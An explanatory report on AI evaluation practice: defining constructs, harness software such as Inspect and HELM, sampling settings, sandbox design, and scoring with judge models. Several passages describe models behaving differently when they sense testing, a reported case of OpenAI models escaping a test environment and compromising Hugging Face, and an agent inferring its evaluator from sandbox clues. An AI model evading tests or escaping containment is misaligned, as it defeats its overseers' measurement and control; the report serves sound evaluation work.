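# How specialists measure AI safety, reliability and robustness, and what would make their results comparable

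## What specialists measure and why their results differ

AI evaluation tests what artificial intelligence systems can do, how they behave and when they fail. Most of it now concerns language models, which generate text in response to text, and agents, which are language models with added software that lets them repeatedly use tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a store of files. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, governments evaluate models to judge risks to the public, and firms that build products on another company's model evaluate those products before customers use them. The result is usually a number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused or the share of tasks that an agent finished.

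Two laboratories can test the same model for safety and get different results even if neither makes a mistake. They may have defined safety differently, asked the model different questions, run it with different settings, or counted the answers differently. Specialists therefore need separate terms for the properties they test and for the quality of the test.

### Safety, reliability and robustness

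*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines safety, reliability and robustness. NIST took the definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a technical specification from two international standards bodies, and is now revising the framework. Reliability is an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

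The three definitions leave testers to decide what the system must do, for how long, under which conditions and across what range of circumstances, so two laboratories that both follow the ISO wording can decide differently. The wording also varies. A magazine article, Future's *7 Techniques for Building Reliable AI Models*, quotes an ISO definition of robustness as steady performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. NIST says a robust system should also keep potential harm to people low when it operates in an unexpected setting, which makes part of safety a matter of robustness. Measurement is easier if harm stays under safety and robustness refers only to how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change.

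A customer-service agent that issues refunds shows why safety, reliability and robustness need separate scores. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), an article by Singapore's AI safety institute, uses customer service to illustrate failures such as inventing a refund policy, processing the wrong refund, or claiming to have taken an action that the system never took. Suppose that a retailer's agent handles 990 of every 1,000 ordinary requests correctly each week for three months. That is a strong reliability result for those conditions and that period. If customers then start to write in Portuguese, the order database begins to return dates in another format, and the figure drops to 700, the agent is not robust, even though it was reliable in its usual setting.

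Other combinations are also possible. An agent that gets 700 requests in 1,000 right, in every language and with every date format, is robust by the ISO definition because its level of performance holds, but it makes too many mistakes for a retailer to want it. An agent that passes nearly every request to a human clerk puts nobody's money at risk, so it is safe, but it is unreliable because it doesn't do its job. An agent can also be reliable and robust but unsafe. This happens when its specification tells it to put the full card number in every confirmation email and it does exactly that, whatever the customer writes. The agent endangers customers' property, but testers who check only against the specification will pass it.

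### From construct to claim

No test measures safety or reliability directly. Evaluators work through a series of steps whose names are fairly settled and appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, completed in July 2026. They start with a construct, the property the test is meant to measure. They then write or choose test items, each a single question, task or scenario. A fixed set of items with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Next they set a protocol, which covers all the choices about how to present the items, run the model and score the output. Running the test produces a score, and someone then makes a claim based on it.

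For the refund agent, the construct might be "grants the refunds that the retailer's policy allows and denies the others". The items might be 300 simulated conversations. The protocol fixes the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools, the number of attempts at each conversation and the test for a correct outcome. The agent's score is 94 per cent, and the retailer announces that its agent follows the refund policy.

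Each step can go wrong by itself. If all 300 simulated customers are polite and have their order numbers ready, the items cover only the easy part of the construct. If the grader reads only the agent's last message, a conversation counts as a success even when the agent announces a refund and never issues it. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to compare what an agent does with what it claims to have done. If a retailer concludes from success in 94 per cent of these conversations that the agent is ready for the public, its claim extends to customers whom nobody simulated.

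The Network advises evaluators to define the construct before they test, state what it leaves out, and measure its components separately. For example, reading a policy correctly and operating a payment tool correctly are different skills, and a single pass rate does not show which one failed. The Network also warns that evaluators who have decided to automate scoring tend to drift towards constructs that a machine can score easily. NIST's draft framework for custom-built tests, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), likewise ties the data from each test event to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure.

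### Validity, repeatability, reproducibility and comparability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives two examples from dangerous-capability testing. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model searches for a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and success may reflect real offensive cyber skill or only skill at solving puzzles. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology.

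External validity is the extent to which test results hold in real use. A test can lack it even when it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a model may behave differently when cues in its input suggest that it is being tested, and real users seldom supply such cues. The Network asks evaluators to report any case in which a model remarks that it is being tested, and adds that the absence of such remarks does not rule the problem out.

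A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets the same result when it runs the test again, and reproducible if a different laboratory does. Even repeatability is hard to achieve with language models. When evaluators set a model's temperature, which controls randomness in its choice of words, to zero, its outputs still vary, partly because of how the company hosting the model groups incoming requests into batches. A test can also be repeatable and reproducible without being valid. The grader that reads only the agent's last message will make the same mistake in every laboratory, giving credit for refunds the agent never issued.

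Two results are comparable when a difference between them can be attributed to the systems and not to how the laboratories tested them. The Network recommends scoring every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but the guidance is less strict about the conditions under which models produce their answers. This is reasonable, because identical conditions can favour one model. If one model works best with terse instructions and another with a numbered list of steps, a laboratory that gives both the terse version is partly measuring how well each model suits that prompt. A laboratory can avoid this through elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until each model shows what it can do, but the result then depends on how much effort went into each model. Identical prompts suit a buyer who will put a model into an existing product, while elicitation suits a government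 that wants to know the most a model could do in capable hands. Readers need to know which method a laboratory chose before they can compare its figure with anyone else's.

### Models and deployed systems

The refund agent is a system, and its language model is one component. Singapore AISI describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product, which may add retrieval from company documents, input and output filters, tools, and sometimes several cooperating agents. A laboratory that tests a model as an agent has to supply the scaffold, which is the code that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A test of a deployed system also tests the system's own scaffold.

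A model test can show that a model tends to make up facts. Only a system test can show whether the retailer's agent makes up a refund policy when the true one is in its document store, or whether a filter catches the false policy before the customer reads it. A system may therefore be better or worse than its model's test results suggest. Singapore AISI warns that a high rank on a public leaderboard does not make a model, or a product that contains it, fit for deployment. It asks evaluators to access the system the way users do, to reproduce its memory, tools and filters, and to isolate the test so that it cannot disrupt live services.

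Practitioners seem to have reached the same view. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, in Singapore and eight other places. According to the pilot's main report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in public-facing applications. Most used test data made for their own use case, and many added adversarial tests or simulations of unusual situations.

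Making a test more realistic tends to improve its external validity but make its results harder to compare. If two retailers with different refund policies each test their own agent on their own simulated customers, the pass rates can't usefully be compared. Singapore AISI lists the comparability of system tests among its unsolved problems. With model benchmarks, anyone with access can run the same items on thirty models and rank them, but the ranking may have little bearing on any product.

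### Who does the testing

Developers test models most closely because they have the model itself, its unreleased versions and the records of earlier tests. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Deployers, the firms that put a model into a product, test the product to decide whether to launch it. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, offers a method for doing so.

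Government institutes test AI companies' models from the outside. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has done so since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members of the Network behind the July guidance: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI expects agreement on method among these institutes to make evaluations more comparable.

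The American institute, which is part of NIST, has also changed its name. It appears in documents from early 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI". The institute's draft guidance of November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), therefore uses "SI" in its title. "Uplift" means the help that a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

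Independent assessors include commercial testing firms and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. METR tests how far models can carry out AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. The categories overlap. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a private company, built a 600-question chemistry benchmark with the American institute and ran about 30 models on it.

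### The Frontier Model Forum on missing standards

Outside assessors often depend on developers for access. An August 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop the most advanced models, describes how those firms use third parties. Some assessors confirm a developer's work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or checking the reasoning from results to conclusions. Some apply their own methods, and others add expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The Forum calls the use of independent methods "robustness" assessment, which is confusing because "robustness" here refers to the strength of the evidence, not to a property of the model.

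The Forum says that assessors often differ in how they design and analyse their studies, and that the lack of technical standards for capability evaluations contributes to this and makes results hard to compare. It gives no figures, so this is the judgement of firms that commission such work, not a measured effect. Bodies with different interests support this view. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The Network's guidance has since filled part of the gap, but it mainly covers automated capability tests and leaves agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies largely to other documents.

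Missing standards only partly explain why results differ. According to the Forum, an assessor repeating a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult because of cost, the variability of the models, and techniques or infrastructure that companies cannot safely share. Elsewhere it recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary. A written standard could specify which prompts and settings a developer should share, but it would not by itself make the developer share them.

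A conclusion is stronger when several assessors reach it by different methods than when they all run the same test, as the Forum points out, so not every difference between assessors is a defect. But when they disagree, nobody can tell whether one of them found a real weakness or merely used a different grader unless each has recorded its method in enough detail.

### Where two laboratories can diverge

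Suppose two laboratories test the refund agent's underlying model, each in a mock-up of the shop, and agree on the construct. They can still differ on six points. Reporting matters more than its place at the end suggests, because readers need the full protocol, not just the headline figure, to allow for the other five differences.

| Point of divergence | One laboratory | The other laboratory |
|---|---|---|
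| Items | Writes polite requests with complete order details | Adds angry customers, missing order numbers and forged receipts |
| Settings | Uses the developer's own service, with low reasoning effort | Uses another hosting company, with high reasoning effort |
| Scaffold | Gives the agent a calculator and a record of earlier messages | Gives it the payment tool alone |
| Scoring | Has a language model grade the agent's final message | Checks the payment record |
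| Statistics | Runs each item once and reports the average | Runs each item ten times and reports a margin of error |
| Reporting | Publishes prompts, settings and failed runs | Publishes the pass rate |

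## Evaluation software: how a test is run

The two laboratories that tested the refund agent's model would each use a harness to send it hundreds of simulated conversations. A harness is software that sends test items to a model, runs any tools, scores the output and keeps a log. A laboratory can write its own, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends existing harnesses because they reduce programming errors and help others repeat the work. Any harness also has dozens of small choices built into it, some of which change the score.

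Inspect is a useful example because several testing organisations use it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute made Inspect open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of frontier models. The institute develops Inspect with Meridian Labs and supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

### One test item in Inspect

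Suppose that in one item, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle she bought 45 days ago, but the retailer's policy allows refunds only within 30 days. The correct outcome is a polite refusal and no payment.

*Inspect*, the main guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes an evaluation as a task with a dataset, a solver and a scorer. Each row of the dataset holds an input, here the customer's first message, and a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for grading. A row can also include files, such as a copy of the order database that lists the kettle.

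The solver covers everything between the input and the final answer. In the simplest case, it calls the model once. More often, a prompt template first adds instructions to the input, such as the retailer's policy and the tone to take with customers. Inspect then sends the prompt to one of more than 20 model providers, or to a model on the laboratory's own machines.

When the test involves an agent, the solver includes a scaffold. Inspect's built-in agent runs in a loop in which the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result, until it submits an answer. In the kettle example, it might look up the order, check the policy and write to the customer. The evaluator chooses the tools and limits the loop. In one example in the guide, an agent plays capture the flag with a limit of 30 messages and three attempts at the answer. Inspect can also pass the item to a finished product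 such as Claude Code or Codex CLI instead of running its own loop.

If the model requests a shell command, Inspect runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox is usually a container, a Linux system that starts in seconds. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *Sandboxing* explains that only the command runs in the sandbox, while the code of the tools and the scorer runs outside it. Each item gets its own sandbox, so a refund that the agent issues in one conversation can't appear in the order database of the next.

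The scorer compares the outcome with the target. Some scorers look for a string or a letter, and others pass the answer to a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. For the kettle test, the evaluator would do better to write a scorer that checks the sandbox's payment database to confirm that no money has left.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect then writes a log containing the solver and generation settings, every item with its output and score, the number of tokens used (a token is a word or part of a word) and any errors. Evaluators should check the log's status field before using a result, because Inspect writes a log even when a run stops early. By default, Inspect stores the raw requests to the model only for the first few calls and for failed ones, so a laboratory that expects an audit should switch on full recording beforehand. If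 someone corrects a score later, Inspect keeps the original value, along with the editor's name and reason.

### LM Evaluation Harness, HELM and Moonshot

LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, began as a tool for "few-shot" testing, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples before the question. It suits researchers who train or compress open models and want to run many academic benchmarks on them. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, it calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This requires access to these probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

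HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, is both a harness and a published collection of results. For each benchmark, its developers fix the items, the prompt, the temperature and the maximum answer length. They run many models under these same conditions, score them on several metrics and release the records for each item.

Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is meant for both companies that test applications and people who test models. It combines ready-made benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The Network names both Moonshot and Inspect as frameworks that come with many public benchmarks and let evaluators swap components. HELM's fixed recipes are most useful to a laboratory that wants to rank thirty models under uniform conditions, while a laboratory testing the refund agent needs Inspect's tools and sandboxes.

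Two harnesses can report very different scores for the same model on a benchmark of the same name. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common format for results, cites a well-known case from 2023. LLaMA 65B, then Meta's largest open model, scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU under HELM and 48.8 under LM Evaluation Harness, a 14.9-point gap that came from the harnesses.

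Two harnesses can easily give the same model different scores on the same multiple-choice test. One may let the model write an answer and look for the letter A, B, C or D. Another may compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers written out in full, so the length and wording of each option affect the result. A model that knows the right answer can fail the first test because it starts its reply with "The", and can fail the second because a wrong option uses more familiar words. Neither procedure is wrong, but a score from one is weak evidence of how the model would score on the other.

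Tools can calculate a metric differently under the same name. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. It equals exp(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the number of units in the text. The script that accompanies GPTQ, a method for compressing models, counts tokens, whereas LM Evaluation Harness counts words or bytes. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error for Llama-2-7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who measured the original model with the GPTQ script and the compressed one with LM Evaluation Harness would therefore report damage that compression did not cause.

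### Settings that move a score

Evaluators using the same harness still have to choose the settings. The Network asks them to document these settings but gives no figures for how much each one affects the results. The effects probably vary too much between models and tasks for a general figure to be useful.

*Prompt format.* In an example from Inspect's guide, a model solves mathematics problems and must end its reply with a line that begins "ANSWER:". The scorer searches for that line and marks the reply incorrect if it is missing. A model that solves a problem but gives the result in an ordinary sentence gets no credit, and a reader who sees only the average score may think the model is bad at mathematics.

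*Temperature.* A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and the software converts these scores into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher, the software picks the higher-scoring token 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100 per cent. Two related settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens before the software picks one.

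*Reasoning effort and token budget.* Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and evaluators can set how much they do. More reasoning generally improves results and costs more, and the Network singles out advanced mathematics as a field where the difference can be large. A token budget limits how much a model may write in total. HELM's settings for one factual-knowledge benchmark allow eight tokens, which is enough for a name or a date, but a model that reasons first would run out of tokens before it answered. With a tight budget, an agent can also fail a task that it would have completed with more tokens.

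*Number of attempts.* Suppose that a model solves an item 60 per cent of the time and makes three independent attempts. Its average score is 60 per cent. If the evaluator takes the majority result, the expected score is 65 per cent. If one success in three is enough, a rule known as pass@3, it is 94 per cent. The 94 per cent figure matters to an attacker who can try a password program repeatedly. A retailer should use the 60 per cent figure, because the customer with the kettle gets only one conversation.

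Several companies may host the same open model. Some quantise it, which means storing its internal numbers at lower precision to save memory, and some accept only shorter inputs. Hosts also make errors, for example in the template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The Network advises evaluators to run a few items first and compare the results with the developer's published scores. This will catch a badly broken installation, but evaluators who stop looking for errors once their figure matches the developer's will tend to confirm the developer's figure.

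A developer may add safeguards to a model, such as filters or training to refuse certain requests. A test of hacking skill run with these safeguards on partly measures refusals, but its result shows a government what the public can get from the model today. Testing without them comes closer to measuring what the model can do, so it is a better guide to what somebody could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. The Network wants evaluators to state which version they tested and to record any attempt to get round the safeguards.

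### Why output varies at temperature zero

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but rounding can still make identical prompts produce different answers. Computers store most numbers at limited precision and round after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

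The way a provider batches its customers' requests can affect a test result, because the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. This shifts the scores of the candidate tokens very slightly. The shift usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may change too. In an agent test, one changed word in a command can lead to a different file and a different result.

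A laboratory that uses someone else's service cannot control the batches, but it can run each item several times and see how far the results spread. The Network recommends this in any case.

### Three models rerun on HELM

Batzner and colleagues tested how closely a rerun reproduces published results. They ran three open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on their own machines, each on the same fourteen HELM benchmarks of single questions and answers, for 42 combinations in all. They then compared each item's score with HELM's published record, matching items by a digital fingerprint of the prompt and correct answer, not by item number.

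Three of the 42 comparisons failed outright, all on Entity-Matching, which tests whether a model can tell if two listings describe the same product. Both sides had the same 1,000 item numbers, but none of the questions matched. HELM uses a fixed random seed to select these items from a table, and a newer version of pandas, a widely used library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order. The same seed therefore led to the same row positions but different products. The researchers confirmed this by running HELM with the old and new versions of pandas. Anyone who had paired the items by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

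The largest gap among the other 39 was for Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. HELM's recipe ends an answer at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia began every answer with a line break, so HELM cut each one to nothing and scored it zero. In the new run, the answers contained text and earned low but nonzero scores. Both runs used a temperature of zero. The records suggest that the official run went through the hosting company Together.ai, while the researchers ran the model themselves with Hugging Face's software.

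On WikiFact, which tests factual knowledge, about 92 per cent of item scores agreed for each of the three models. The recipe sets the temperature to 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². If that probability were 4 per cent for every item, two runs would agree on 92 per cent of items, nearly always because both failed. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a hard benchmark has been reproduced. The records also differed, because the recipe specifies five answers to each question and HELM's official files hold only one.

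Smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, and the researchers could not tell whether quantisation, numerical precision or another part of the installation caused them.

These models are old and small, and the tests involve no tools or long conversations, so the results should be easy to reproduce. The researchers could also inspect both sets of answers and run the models themselves. An outside laboratory that tests a commercial agent through a paid service has much less information to explain any difference between its figure and the developer's.

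### Elicitation and the three-way split

Default settings can make a model look weaker than it is, for example because it misreads an instruction, refuses a harmless question or answers in a format that the scorer doesn't recognise. Elicitation is meant to find and fix such problems. The Network treats it as an experiment, in which evaluators change something, look at the effect and record what they changed and why. In a test of typical performance, the adjusted set-up should match the way people will use the model, even if another set-up would score higher.

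The danger is overfitting. Suppose that an evaluator tries twenty prompts that are in truth equally good. One of them will score highest on the items at hand, mostly by luck, and if the evaluator reports that score, it will overstate what the model can do. The Network calls this failure to keep the data apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets that share no items:

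- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, which evaluators read closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30 per cent, which they leave alone until the tuning is over and use only for the reported score.

For 300 refund conversations, this might mean 4 for exploration, 220 for tuning and 76 for the final score. The margin of error with 76 conversations is about twice as wide as with all 300. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. A laboratory with 10,000 conversations could tune on a few hundred and keep thousands for the final score.

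Public benchmarks rarely come with such a split, so two laboratories that each make their own will report scores on different items. They can avoid this by agreeing on the evaluation set before either starts tuning.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

Elicitation again raises the choice between testing all models under identical conditions and testing each under the conditions that suit it. This choice can matter a lot, as some results that Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard show. In this benchmark, agents try to reproduce the findings of scientific papers from the papers' code. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the total cost of the run.

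| Model | With the Claude Code scaffold | With the CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2 per cent, $332 | 51.1 per cent, $412 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8 per cent, $87 | 42.2 per cent, $169 |

Two laboratories could each test both models under identical conditions and reach opposite conclusions: the older Opus 4.1 would be better if both models used CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 would be far ahead if both used Claude Code. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 45. Opus 4.1's lead under CORE-Agent is four tasks, which may be chance, but Opus 4.5's 16-task lead under Claude Code is much harder to attribute to chance. When each model uses the scaffold that suits it better, Opus 4.5 scores 77.8% and Opus 4.1 scores 51.1%.

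Identical conditions therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison. Using the best settings is also a problem, because nobody knows when they have found them. A developer that has worked with its model for months will get better results from it than an outside tester with two weeks, so a comparison of their results reflects their experience as well as the models.

Spending more per task doesn't guarantee a higher score either. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark in the same collection, GPT-5.4 solved 45.1 per cent of tasks with Codex at about $0.70 each, and the same share with OpenClaw at about $1.00 each. With the Cocoa Agent scaffold, it solved 36.6 per cent at $2.30 each.

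A reasonable compromise is to standardise the tuning effort instead of the settings. Each model would get the same tuning items, number of tuning rounds and spending limit, and the laboratory would publish the score with default settings next to the tuned one. The difference between the two scores would show how much the tuning contributed. The choice of limit would still matter, since equal spending gives a cheap model many more tokens than an expensive one, but readers could at least see what the laboratory held equal.

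Governments have another reason to prefer the best settings when they test for dangerous capabilities. Underestimating a model's ability to attack computer networks is a worse error than overestimating it.

### The sandbox as part of the instrument

In an agent test, the sandbox is a safety measure, but it also affects the score because it is the environment in which the agent works. The UK AI Security Institute gives a sample configuration with one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. An agent whose sensible solution needs a gigabyte will fail under that configuration but succeed in a laboratory that allows more memory.

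Other differences are harder to spot. Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and raise no error when they cut the rest, so an agent may work from incomplete output. The default software image can also change when its publisher releases an update, much as the pandas library did in the HELM reruns. The UK AI Security Institute advises evaluators who want to control such updates to pin the image, which means specifying an exact version by its digital fingerprint.

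By default, Inspect generates a configuration that cuts the container off from the network. If the evaluator supplies a custom configuration, it replaces the generated one entirely, and the container has outbound internet access unless the evaluator disables it. Two laboratories can therefore run the same test with the same harness, one offline and one online. This difference is serious on a public benchmark, because an agent with internet access may find the answers. The Network recommends disabling internet access wherever the test doesn't need it.

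Isolating a model during a test protects people and systems outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* rates isolation on three scales: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the model can reach over the network. For high-risk tests, the toolkit offers full virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host more strongly than containers do. The institute has helped METR, Apollo Research and its own American counterpart adopt these sandboxes. When it released the toolkit, the institute was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident, and it described defences against models that deliberately attack their sandbox as a subject for research.

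That research has since become more urgent, because test designers can no longer assume that an agent will stay inside its test environment. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions the best-known case, in which OpenAI models left their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

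A sandbox should therefore contain nothing worth taking and should start with every outside connection closed. METR built Hawk, its platform for running Inspect, on this principle. The trusted part of the system makes all calls to the model and holds the key and service address needed to make them. The part in which the agent runs commands has neither, and Hawk blocks its outgoing connections unless the evaluator has allowed them.

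An escape can also make the score unreliable, because the score may reflect what the agent found on the outside system it reached. The laboratory therefore cannot count the run as evidence of the skill it set out to test. It should exclude the affected items, state how many there were, and report the escape as a separate finding.

Closing every connection would make many tests unrealistic, since real agents work with websites, payment services and other people's computers. Evaluators can recover some realism by simulating those services. Inspect can run several containers for one item and let them communicate with each other but not with the outside. The refund agent could then deal with a simulated bank and courier. However, convincing simulations take time to build, and two laboratories will build them differently.

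Agents can also learn about their evaluation from inside a sandbox. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026), UK AI Security Institute staff placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite some precautions, the agent named the organisation, inferred the identity of one human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If an agent can work out that a government safety institute is running it, it has a strong hint that it is being tested. Since each laboratory's sandbox contains different clues, the same model might behave well in one and badly in another, even with identical items, prompts and settings.

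## Scoring answers and checking transcripts

After the refund agent's last simulated conversation, the laboratory has logs but no score. Someone has to decide which conversations the agent handled correctly. Someone also has to decide which runs should count, because an agent can reach the right outcome without using the skill under test.

### Programs, experts and judges

Exact-match scorers, which look for a stored string, suit items with one short correct answer, such as a date, a multiple-choice letter or a capture-the-flag string. Programmatic scorers run a check, such as executing tests on repaired code or, in the kettle test, querying the payment database. Both kinds are inexpensive to run and always give the same output the same score, so two laboratories using the same scoring code will score a given answer identically.

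Scorers can agree and still be wrong. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases from several testing organisations in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, led to a 16 per cent underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, the range of accepted answers was too narrow, which led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Scoring can also be too generous. Maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, would have rejected half of the solutions that passed its tests.

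Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent must follow a policy document while serving simulated customers and changing bookings in a database. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They then gave judge models the full log and the reference answer, but not the official grade, asked whether the agent deserved to pass, and checked each question by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors: nine conflicted with the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading faults. Without those tasks, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

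These averages imply that the models solved only about 1.6 per cent of the flawed tasks on every attempt, so the flawed half of the benchmark measured almost nothing. But a search that starts from failed tasks mostly finds errors that make agents fail and is less likely to find tasks that agents pass undeservedly, so 40.0 per cent may be somewhat too high.

Human experts can judge what no program can check, such as whether a refusal was courteous and accurate, or whether a laboratory procedure would work. They mark against a rubric, a written set of criteria with examples for each grade. Their time is expensive, and they disagree with one another. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends one careful annotator for factual questions and several for matters of judgement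 such as harmfulness. When there are several, the laboratory can take the majority view or use a statistical model that allows for each annotator's habits.

Raters should not see an automated grader's verdict before they give their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend films and products, the labelling form showed raters the grader's verdict. Seeing a verdict tends to pull people's answers towards it, so the form probably made the grader look more accurate than it was.

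A judge model can apply a rubric to thousands of long answers, more than a panel of experts could grade. Dubois and colleagues describe typical mistakes these judges make. Some start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or cite content that isn't there. They can also fail to follow long transcripts, and they can score answers higher for being longer or for coming from themselves or similar models. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. Evaluators can reduce these mistakes by marking where the transcript begins and ends, defining every grade, splitting long transcripts, and having the judge give its reasoning and cite the relevant lines before the grade. They still have to measure how often the judge is wrong, and measure it again whenever they change the judge model.

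### Validating a judge and correcting its score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose an automated judge reads 1,000 of the refund agent's conversations and flags 120 of them, or 12 per cent, as containing an invented refund policy. To check the judge's accuracy, people label a sample of the conversations. The laboratory then compares their labels with the judge's to calculate its sensitivity, the share of conversations with an invented policy that it flags, and its specificity, the share of clean conversations that it does not flag. In this example, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.95.

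Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, the formula gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the observed rate as the sum of correct flags and false alarms, then solving for the true rate. In 1,000 conversations, the agent invents a policy in about 82. The judge correctly flags 74 of these and wrongly flags 46 of the other 918, for a total of 120 flags.

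Another laboratory, testing the same agent, might use a more cautious judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99. That judge would catch 58 of the 82 inventions and raise 9 false alarms, so the laboratory would report about 6.7 per cent. The agent's reported rate would be nearly twice as high in one laboratory as in the other, but both would get 8.2 per cent after correcting for their judges' errors.

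Lee and colleagues also show that a judge's raw figure is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − specificity − sensitivity), and too low when it is above. The threshold is 33 per cent for the judge with the higher sensitivity and about 3 per cent for the cautious one. Rates of unsafe behaviour are often low, so false alarms deserve particular attention in safety tests.

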